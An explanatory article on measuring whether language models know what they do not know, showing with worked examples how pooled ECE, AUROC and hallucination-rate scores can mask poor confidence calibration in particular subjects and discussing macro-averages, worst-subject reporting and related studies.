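# How aggregate benchmark scores hide subject-specific failures of AI self-knowledge

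## What it means for a model to know what it does not know

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. It can answer questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers will be wrong. A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a warning, such as a low confidence score or an admission that the model does not know. Researchers use the term *self-knowledge* for how well such warnings track whether the answers are right. The term does not imply consciousness. Testers usually report self-knowledge as one score across many subjects, and that score can look acceptable even when the warnings in a particular subject are worthless.

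In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 1,500 multiple-choice questions and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam-style collection covering 57 subjects, and Cacioli sorted them into six groups of 250. On applied and professional questions, such as law, medicine and accounting, the model got 29 wrong, and its confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from this group, the right answer had the higher confidence about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. On formal reasoning, which includes mathematics, the model got 41 wrong and the same figure was 54%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Over all 1,500 questions, it was 65%.

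Forty-one errors is a small sample, and the 95% interval for formal reasoning runs from 45% to 63%. A weak signal may therefore exist, though the interval is still well below the one for applied questions (74% to 89%). Cacioli also found that the ranking of all six groups for a single model changes considerably from one half of the questions to the other. The case is therefore an example of an uneven profile, not evidence of a fixed trait of GPT-5.4.

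All of these figures come from two pieces of data for each answer, the model's confidence and whether the answer was right. Self-knowledge is measured as the relation between the two. Computing it takes more than one answer but doesn't require looking inside the model. Self-knowledge is also separate from knowledge, so a model that gets most questions wrong still has excellent self-knowledge if it gives low confidence to exactly those answers.

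### How a model can signal doubt

*Confidence* is a number attached to an answer, and testers have several ways to get one.

- **Stated confidence.** The tester asks the model to write a number beside its answer, as Cacioli did with GPT-5.4.
- **Token probabilities.** Software reads off the probability the model assigned to each token of its answer and averages the logarithms, the method in Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a separate paper on signal detection.
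- **Sample agreement.** The tester puts the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer comes back.
- **Abstention.** The tester tells the model that declining is better than answering wrongly, and records whether it declines.

These signals overlap only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, the correlation between stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other. The signals also differ in resolution, which is how well they separate likely successes from likely failures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sample agreement has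 roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence but requires about ten times as much computation. A claim that a model "knows its limits" is therefore incomplete without specifying which signal was used.

Abstention is a cruder signal than the others because it is binary and depends on how unsure a model must be before it declines to answer. Two models could be equally good at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct, yet one might decline 5% of the questions and the other 50%.

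### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence figures can fail in calibration or in discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often answers are right. A model whose answers at 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time is poorly calibrated. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it can be poor whatever the level of confidence.

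An example in Cacioli's signal-detection paper shows how a less accurate model can be better at identifying its own errors. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% of them right. Model B gets 80% right, giving 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones. Over 1,000 questions, A makes 100 errors, with the same confidence as its right answers, while B makes 200, all at 60% confidence. A user of B can catch every error by checking only those 200 answers, but a user of A must check all 1,000. B is therefore more useful if someone reads the confidence scores. Otherwise, A is better because it is more accurate.

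A nevertheless scores better than B on *expected calibration error* (ECE), the most common measure of calibration. ECE sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by size. All of A's answers fall in one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its ECE is zero. B has two groups. The 80% of its answers given at 95% confidence are all right, a gap of 5 points, and the 20% given at 60% confidence are all wrong, a gap of 60 points. B's ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. ECE does not measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B's fault is also easier to repair, because anyone who has seen its record can learn to read 60% as "wrong". A's confidence is the same for every answer, so relabelling it cannot show which answers to check.

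Calibration still matters. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which a model reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, but a user who takes the numbers at face value will trust every error.

### The measures, worked on six answers

In this example, a model gives six answers. Three have 90% confidence, and two of those are right. The other three have 60% confidence, and one of those is right. In the formulas below, $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$ as a fraction, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $N$ is the number of answers.

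**ECE.** Sort the answers into $M$ groups by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

The upper group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.667, a gap of 0.233. The lower group has a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.333, a gap of 0.267. The groups are the same size, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. *Overconfidence*, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is also 0.25 (0.75 minus 0.50), because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups. The two measures differ when confidence is too high in one group and too low in another, since the opposite gaps cancel in overconfidence but add up in ECE. Model B above, for example, has an overconfidence of 0.08 and an ECE of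 0.16.

ECE depends partly on how answers are grouped. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used ten groups of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Other researchers put an equal number of answers in each group. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

**Brier score.** Square the distance between each confidence and the outcome, and take the mean:

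$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The two right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 60%, the right answer contributes 0.16 and the wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 1.71, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of 0.285. Lower is better, so these six answers score worse than a model that gave 50% confidence to every answer, which would score 0.25. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, it ranks the two hypothetical models in the more sensible order, with B (0.074) ahead of A (0.090).

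**AUROC.** The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but the curve is not needed to understand it. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. With $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\right)$$

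The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The right answers have confidences 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones have 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. Each right answer at 0.9 has higher confidence than two wrong answers and the same confidence as one, so it adds 2.5 points. The right answer at 0.6 has lower confidence than one wrong answer and the same confidence as two, so it adds 1 point. The total is 6 out of 9, or 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 1. The percentages for GPT-5.4 at the start were AUROCs.

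An AUROC of 0.7 is less useful in practice than it sounds. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also means withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers are still withheld, and that share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

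A lower AUROC in one subject may reflect weaker command of that subject rather than a specific failure of self-monitoring. Servajean and Servajean point out that the information available for judging an answer depends on how well the model can do the task. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, but it assumes a choice between two alternatives, and Cacioli argues that it has no proper meaning for open-ended questions. For a user deciding which answers to check, the uncorrected AUROC is the relevant figure anyway.

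**Hallucination rate.** This measure uses abstentions in place of confidence numbers. It comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall built by the firm Artificial Analysis. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $p$ partial answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

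Suppose a model faces six questions, gets two right, one partly right and two wrong, and declines one. The rate is 2/(1 + 2 + 1), or 50%. If the model had declined one of the questions it got wrong, the rate would have been 25% and its accuracy would have been the same.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes the questions a model answered correctly. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It got about 49% of all the questions wrong, which is 81% of the 61% it failed to answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22% of the questions. A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy beside it.

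### Benchmarks, pooled scores and macro-averages

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule, so different people can test different models on the same material. Two examples are MMLU and AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions in its first version. Both cover many subjects, so anyone who reports a single score has to choose how to combine the results from each subject.

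A *pooled score* is calculated over all the questions together, so subjects with more questions count more. A *macro-average* is the mean of the subject scores, so every subject counts equally. If a model gets 90% of 900 history questions right and 50% of 100 chemistry questions, its pooled accuracy is 86% and its macro-average is 70%. The pooled score is the accuracy to expect for a user whose questions are split between subjects as they are in the benchmark, while the macro-average applies to a user who is equally likely to ask about either subject.

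A pooled AUROC can differ from the mean of the subjects' AUROCs even when the subjects are the same size. GPT-5.4's six groups had 250 questions each, but its pooled AUROC is 0.649 and the mean of the six groups' AUROCs is about 0.695. The pooled figure also compares right answers in one subject with wrong answers in another, which no single subject's AUROC does.

### From 2022 to the present

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mostly before any training to act as an assistant. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The researchers then showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. The probability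 the model gave to "true", called P(True), separated good answers from bad ones, and worked better when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts at the same question.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested self-knowledge more directly by training a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For training data, they sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and marked each answer right or wrong. On new trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on short Python programs, 0.624 on school mathematics problems, and 0.606 on a test of completing passages from stories.

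Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. On the story test, the model gave low predictions to nearly everything, so its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Training on the other tasks as well, including the story test, lowered the score to 0.108. Some self-knowledge did transfer, but the amount depended heavily on the new task, and nobody could have predicted it from the trivia result.

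P(IK) may not count as self-knowledge, because a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points, so most of the signal may well have been general difficulty.

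Later work supports the qualifier "mostly". Yona and colleagues collected published AUROCs for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across models and methods. This is clearly better than chance, but too low to filter out wrong answers without also discarding many correct ones.

The evidence for good calibration is weaker for the assistants that people use. Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in models trained further on human feedback, though a single adjustment to the spread of the probabilities largely fixed it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. Ordinary training on text should leave a model calibrated about the meaning of its answers, provided it can predict its own spread of answers from the question. The theory does not predict this for models that have gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards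 preferred outputs, or for models that reason step by step before answering. When Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to state their confidence, average confidence was 88%, but the models were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions, as would happen if confidence fell less than accuracy as questions got harder.

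Evidence on what makes self-knowledge better or worse is patchy. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds that larger models generally have better self-knowledge, though from few data points, and that the effect of training after the initial text-prediction stage is unsettled. Studies disagree on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge.

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that this second skill may be inherently difficult. Recent results cast some doubt on that conjecture. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. (The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the 2025 figures are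 not strictly comparable.) A model could get a low rate just by being reluctant to answer, but Carbon also has the highest net score, 54, which is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. Together the two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong, so roughly 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. A model that declined at random would need to know about 93% of the material to match that, and the highest accuracy on the test is 68%, from Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon must therefore have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. These scores don't show how many correct answers it withheld, which is what worries Yona and colleagues.

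## How a pooled score can look good while one subject fails

ECE, AUROC and the hallucination rate combine subjects differently, so each can hide a failure in one subject in a different way. The examples below use invented numbers that readers can check by hand.

### Cancellation

Suppose a benchmark has 900 general questions and 100 on toxicology, and a model answers all of them with 80% confidence. It gets 756 of the general questions right (84%) and 44 of the toxicology questions (44%). That makes 800 right out of 1,000, or 80%. Every answer falls in the same confidence group, and accuracy in that group equals confidence, so the pooled ECE is zero.

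Yet a toxicologist who relies on the model will find more than half its toxicology answers wrong. The model is overconfident by 36 points in toxicology and underconfident by 4 points on general questions. There are nine times as many general questions, so the two gaps cancel exactly in the pooled average (0.9 × 4 = 0.1 × 36).

The same arithmetic works for any number of subjects. Take all the answers a model gives at confidence $c$. Let $w_s(c)$ be the share of them that belong to subject $s$, and $\mathrm{acc}_s(c)$ the accuracy within that share. Then

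$$\mathrm{acc}(c)-c=\sum_s w_s(c)\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_s(c)-c\bigr)$$

At confidence $c$, the pooled gap between accuracy and confidence is the weighted average of the subjects' gaps. Calibration at $c$ therefore requires only that this average be zero. Multicalibration is stricter and requires the gap to be zero within every group in a chosen collection.

If every subject is calibrated, the pool is too, so a pooled gap always means that at least one subject has a gap. But a subject can have a large gap even when the pool has none. At 80% confidence, the model could get all 100 toxicology questions wrong and still have an ECE of zero, provided it got 800 of the 900 general ones right. Higher confidence limits how large the hidden gap can be. At 95%, an ECE of zero requires a toxicology accuracy of at least 50%, and accuracy can be that low only if every general answer is right.

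In ECE, gaps cancel only between answers in the same confidence group. If the model had given its toxicology answers 90% confidence, they would have formed their own group and the ECE would have been 0.082. Average overconfidence adds up signed gaps over the whole benchmark, so gaps can cancel even between answers in different groups.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the general form of this problem, known as *grouping loss*, in which cases with the same confidence have different true chances of being right. In their example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer, while only 20% of people in another do. Calibration measures cannot detect this because they use only the average outcome at each confidence level.

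The Brier score includes grouping loss but doesn't show where it comes from. In the toxicology example, the pooled Brier score is 0.160. Changing the confidence to 84% on general questions and 44% on toxicology would lower it to 0.146. The difference of 0.014 is the part of the grouping loss that comes from differences between the two subjects. The full loss may be larger, because toxicology may itself contain easy and hard topics. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in language models, for groups that users define and for groups that an algorithm finds.

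A pooled score can look good even when the gaps only roughly cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, simulated 10,000 cases in three clusters. Confidence was correct in one cluster, too high in another by one unit on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of being right), and too low in the third by the same amount. For cases at 80% confidence, the true chances of being right were about 80%, 60% and 92%, which average 77% if the clusters contribute equally. The pooled calibration plot looked close to perfect.

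### False discrimination

AUROC can mislead in a different way, because a model can raise its pooled score by telling easy subjects from hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions on history and 500 on tax law. The model gets 90% of the history questions right, with 95% confidence in every answer, and 50% of the tax law questions right, with 70% confidence in every answer. Within each subject, all the confidences are the same, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie and AUROC is exactly 0.50.

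The pooled AUROC also compares answers across subjects. The model has 450 right and 50 wrong answers in history, and 250 of each in tax law, which makes 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the right answer has higher confidence, and half a point for a tie. The table's "constant confidence" column gives the points for this model, and the last column gives the points for a second model, described below.

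| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points, constant confidence | Points, mismatched levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | History | 22,500 | 11,250 | 22,500 |
| History | Tax law | 112,500 | 112,500 | 0 |
| Tax law | History | 12,500 | 0 | 12,500 |
| Tax law | Tax law | 62,500 | 31,250 | 62,500 |
| Total | | 210,000 | 155,000 | 97,500 |
| Pooled AUROC | | | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The pooled AUROC is 155,000/210,000, or about 0.74. All of the excess over 0.50 comes from pairs that match a correct history answer with a wrong tax answer. The model's confidence depends on the subject, not on whether the answer is correct. Someone with answers from both subjects can still use the confidence scores by checking the tax answers first, but the scores don't help a tax lawyer decide which tax answers to check.

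Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general formula. With $R_s$ right answers in subject $s$, $W_t$ wrong answers in subject $t$, and totals $R$ and $W$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\sum_s\sum_t\frac{R_s W_t}{R\,W}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{st}$$

Here $\mathrm{AUROC}_{st}$ compares right answers from $s$ with wrong answers from $t$. The terms with $s=t$ are the ordinary subject AUROCs, and the rest compare answers across subjects. Pooling can hide the failure just as well when confidence varies within subjects. In Sudjianto and Liu's example, six cases in two clusters have a pooled AUROC of 0.89, but one cluster has an AUROC of only 0.5.

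The share of pairs that cross subjects grows quickly with the number of subjects. If $K$ subjects have the same size and accuracy, only one pair in $K$ comes from within a subject. MMLU has 57 subjects. If they were equal in size and accuracy, less than 2% of the pairs would come from within a subject, so the pooled AUROC would barely measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in any of them.

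Mismatched confidence levels can also push the pooled AUROC below the AUROC for every subject. Suppose a second model has the same accuracies, but gives 60% confidence to right history answers and 50% to wrong ones, and 95% to right tax law answers and 85% to wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 in both subjects. But every wrong tax answer has higher confidence than every right history answer, which puts 112,500 pairs in the wrong order and lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

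The direction of the distortion depends on whether the subject with higher confidence also has higher accuracy. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) shows this with two simulated sets of scans. Raising all the scores in one set inflated the combined AUROC if that set also had more cancers, and deflated it if the set had fewer. At some combinations of score increase and number of cancers, the combined AUROC equalled the AUROC for each set. A pooled AUROC can therefore match the subject AUROCs even when confidence levels are not comparable across subjects.

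Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found false discrimination in real data where the groups were individual problems rather than subjects. Earlier researchers had trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict early in an attempt whether it would succeed. Bulut reconstructed one such result and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. A later check for differences within problems found a small signal, concentrated in three of them. Nearly all of the apparent foresight was therefore information about which problems were easy.

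Whether to use pooled or within-subject AUROC depends on what the user does with the confidence scores. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) recommends the average of the within-task figures if people rank answers only within a task, and the pooled figure if one ranking covers all tasks. For example, a hospital that checks answers from every department in a single queue would need the pooled figure, while a department that checks only its own answers would need the figure for that department.

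### Dilution in the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. Suppose a test has 600 questions each on geography and pharmacology. In geography, a model fails to answer 180 correctly, and 18 of those are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 10%. In pharmacology, it fails to answer only 50 correctly, but 40 of those are wrong answers, so the rate is 80%. The pooled rate is (18 + 40)/(180 + 50) = 58/230, or about 25%.

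The two subjects have the same number of questions, so a reader might expect something near the midpoint, 45%. But the weights are the counts of non-correct answers:

$$\frac{180}{230}\times 10\%+\frac{50}{230}\times 80\%\approx 25\%$$

Geography has 78% of the weight and pharmacology 22%. The better a model knows a subject, the less that subject affects its pooled rate, even if the model almost never admits ignorance there. Making the subjects equal in size doesn't fix this. Jackson and colleagues also report a net score alongside the hallucination rate, but it divides by all the questions, so each subject counts in proportion to its size.

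These weights also change whenever the model does. Suppose a new version learns more geography and fails on only 30 geography questions, giving wrong answers to 3 of them. Its hallucination rate in geography is still 10%, and its pharmacology results haven't changed. It gives 43 wrong answers in total, down from 58, yet its pooled hallucination rate is 43/80, or 54%, more than double the old one. Anyone tracking only the pooled rate would conclude that the model had become much more likely to guess.

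### Composition

So far the benchmark's mix of subjects has been fixed, but a user's questions may come in quite different proportions. In the toxicology example, if a fraction $t$ of the user's questions are about toxicology, the model's accuracy is $84-40t$ percent and its overconfidence is $40t-4$ points. Overconfidence therefore rises from zero at the benchmark's mix of 10% toxicology to 16 points at 50%.

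For a user who asks only toxicology questions, the model's accuracy is 44%, and its overconfidence and ECE are both 36 points. Its Brier score is 0.376, compared with 0.160 on the benchmark's mix of questions. The model is the same in both cases. The ECE of zero correctly described its performance on the benchmark's mix, which differs from this user's.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested how much a benchmark's mix of questions affects models' accuracy. They sorted the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters and measured how evenly each model performed across them. Then they removed questions from over-represented clusters. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where performance was even, but it often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions where performance was uneven. Part of this difference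 may be because they removed more questions from the uneven benchmarks. The study measured accuracy, not self-knowledge, but the mix of questions can affect any score that averages over them.

### Is this Simpson's paradox?

In Simpson's paradox, a statistical relationship reverses or disappears when data is split into groups or when the groups are merged. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a case from tests of whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The results showed no such effect overall, but separating ambiguous contexts from the rest showed significant worsening for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

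False discrimination fits this definition well because confidence and correctness are related in the pooled data for history and tax law, but not within either subject. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a geographical version under the same name. In a synthetic map, a point's east–west position helps predict where events occur over the whole region, but the AUROCs in its two parts are 0.47 and 0.50. The model with mismatched confidence levels shows a reversal, since its confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each subject but does slightly worse than chance in the pooled data.

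In the toxicology example, two gaps of opposite sign cancel to give a pooled gap of zero, but cancellation can't reverse a gap that all the subjects share. The pooled gap is a weighted average of the subjects' gaps, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A model that is overconfident in every subject must therefore be overconfident overall.

Any one model's hallucination rate is also an average of this kind, so the paradox can appear only in a comparison of two models. Suppose the new version of the model from the geography and pharmacology example also declines one more question in each subject that it would otherwise have got wrong. Its rates are now 2/30 (7%) in geography and 39/50 (78%) in pharmacology, both better than the old version's 10% and 80%. But its pooled rate is 41/80 (51%), about twice the old version's 25%, because pharmacology has more weight in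 the new version's average.

Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if, roughly, its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The Brier score is collapsible, with the number of questions as the weights, and AUROC isn't. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (Vellaisamy, 2014) surveys the close links between collapsibility and Simpson's paradox. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) describes the same behaviour in the odds ratio, a common measure of a treatment's effect. In its example, the ratio is similar in two subgroups but almost twice as large in the whole population. The paper distinguishes this from confounding, in which some third factor distorts a comparison. Similarly, a pooled AUROC can fall outside the range of the subject AUROCs without any hidden cause, because it includes cross-subject pairs.

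Reversals also occur in comparisons between confidence methods. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods on 11,019 published answers from one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, to questions from four tasks. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, they found 239 pairs in which the same method won on all four tasks. For 66 of those pairs, the losing method scored higher overall on some mix of the tasks. In one pair, a method based on the probability of the answer's tokens led a method based on agreement between sampled answers by 8 AUROC points when the tasks had equal shares. Replacing about 17% of the questions with questions from other tasks in the set was enough to put it one point behind.

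The researchers searched for mixes that produced reversals, so 66 out of 239 is not an estimate of how often users would meet one. The result also depends on how answers are marked. Of 62 reversals found in the other half of the data, only 13 held up in the confirmation half under all three ways of deciding which answers were correct. All 66 disappeared once the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task. This suggests that mismatched confidence levels were the main cause, as in the history and tax law example.

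### Macro-average or worst subject?

Evaluators usually keep large subjects from outweighing small ones by using a macro-average, which is the plain mean of the subjects' separate scores. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) calculate each measure within each of six domains and then average the six results. Models do very well in some domains, such as rivers and languages, and much worse in others, such as regions and awards. The researchers argue that the easy domains would dominate a pooled score and hide poor calibration in the hard ones, where reliable confidence matters most.

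That argument holds for a benchmark with subjects of unequal size, but the paper's benchmark has 2,000 questions in every domain, so equal weights make almost no difference to average accuracy or confidence. AUROC does change, because calculating it within each domain removes the cross-domain pairs. The benefit therefore comes mainly from splitting the data by domain before calculating the scores, and much less from the equal weights.

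The toxicology example shows the two effects separately. In the table, the 900 general questions count first as one subject and then as nine subjects of 100 questions each, all with 84% accuracy. ECE and overconfidence are in percentage points.

| Measure | Pooled | Macro-average, 2 subjects | Macro-average, 10 subjects | Worst subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 20 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
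| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.376 |

With two subjects, the macro-average of ECE is 20 points, which is large enough to notice. Splitting the general questions into nine subjects lowers it to 7.2 points without changing any of the model's answers. The macro-average of overconfidence returns to zero, because gaps with opposite signs cancel just as they do in a pooled score. With 56 subjects like the general ones and one like toxicology, the macro-average of ECE would be below 5 points. A macro-average prevents large subjects from dominating the score, but it can still hide one bad subject among many good ones.

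The macro-average also doesn't show how much calibration varies between subjects. A model with an ECE of 7.2 points in all ten subjects would have the same macro-average as this one, but a toxicologist would much prefer it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a milder real case, in forecasts for three biological datasets. Even after separate recalibration for each dataset, one classifier's Brier scores ranged from 0.144 on the best dataset to 0.203 on the worst.

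Reporting the worst subject's name and score shows the failure directly. In the example, that score is 36 points, however finely the evaluator divides the other subjects. For ECE, overconfidence and the Brier score, no mix of the tested subjects can score worse than the worst subject, provided the model performs as it did on the test. This guarantee is useful to a developer who can't predict what people will ask.

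A worst-subject figure has its own weaknesses. It reflects only one subject, so it may not change when a model improves in nine subjects out of ten. The worst subject may be irrelevant to a particular user, and a subject with few questions can come last by chance. If the figure is a Brier score, the worst subject may just be the hardest, because even perfectly calibrated confidence scores poorly when the model can't tell which of its answers are right. A failure in one part of a subject also stays hidden unless the evaluator splits that subject further.

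The guarantee also fails for AUROC. The model with mismatched confidence levels had a perfect AUROC in every subject but 0.46 in the pool. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that one method can beat another in every subject, and in every mix of two subjects, and still lose on an equal mix of three. In their language-model data, every reversal also appeared in some mix of two tasks, so reversals that need three may be rare in practice. If users will rank answers from several subjects together, an evaluator still needs a pooled AUROC, calculated on the mix of subjects those users will have, as well as the AUROC for each subject.

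## What tests across general subjects have found

Three projects have tested self-knowledge across enough subjects to compare them. Cacioli's Atlas used exam questions and asked models to state their confidence. Cacioli's signal-detection study used trivia questions and computed confidence from token probabilities. AA-Omniscience uses difficult factual questions and counts how often a model declines to answer. Several smaller studies report calibration by subject, and some find little variation.

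### Thirty-three models on exam questions

Cacioli ran the Atlas tests in March and April 2026 on 33 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Qwen and Zhipu. Their accuracy ranged from 39%, for Google's Gemma 3 1B, to 95%. Cacioli put each of the 1,500 MMLU questions in a new conversation and asked for the letter of an answer and a confidence figure, without inviting the model to reason first. Platform timeouts cut twelve runs short. After Cacioli removed answers with no usable letter or confidence figure, 46,157 remained.

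For each of the six groups, the table gives the average AUROC, the standard deviation across models, and the number of models for which the group ranked first or last.

| Question group | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | First in | Last in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.112 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.079 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.124 | 4 | 9 |
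| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 0.080 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.089 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.100 | 2 | 7 |

Comparing six groups in pairs takes 15 tests, and a few differences are likely to look significant by luck. Cacioli therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next by 14, and so on. After the correction, applied questions were still significantly ahead of formal reasoning, natural science, humanities, and social and moral questions. Their lead over factual recall was not significant (corrected p = 0.14), and neither was any difference among the other five groups. The closest to significance was factual recall's lead over natural science, at 0.057. The Atlas therefore supports a claim about applied questions but not a ranking of all six groups.

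The top and bottom of the table are fairly stable. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, applied questions came first every time, while formal reasoning and natural science were in the bottom two 93% and 92% of the time. Keeping only the figures whose 95% interval was no wider than 0.25 widened the gap between applied questions, which averaged 0.754, and formal reasoning, which averaged 0.586.

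Individual models differ a good deal from the averages. Applied questions ranked first for fewer than half of the models, and social and moral questions ranked last more often than any other group, even though their mean was the third highest. The Atlas has too few questions to profile a single model reliably, so its averages are more dependable.

Differences in subject knowledge don't explain the Atlas ordering, although weaker knowledge can lower a model's AUROC. Applied questions had the lowest average accuracy of the six groups, 83%, and humanities had the highest, 92%, yet models gave better warning of their mistakes on applied questions. Within models, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across groups, with a correlation of 0.01. The mix of questions could still affect the ordering in other ways. For example, a group with more ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys would have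 a lower AUROC however well the models judged themselves.

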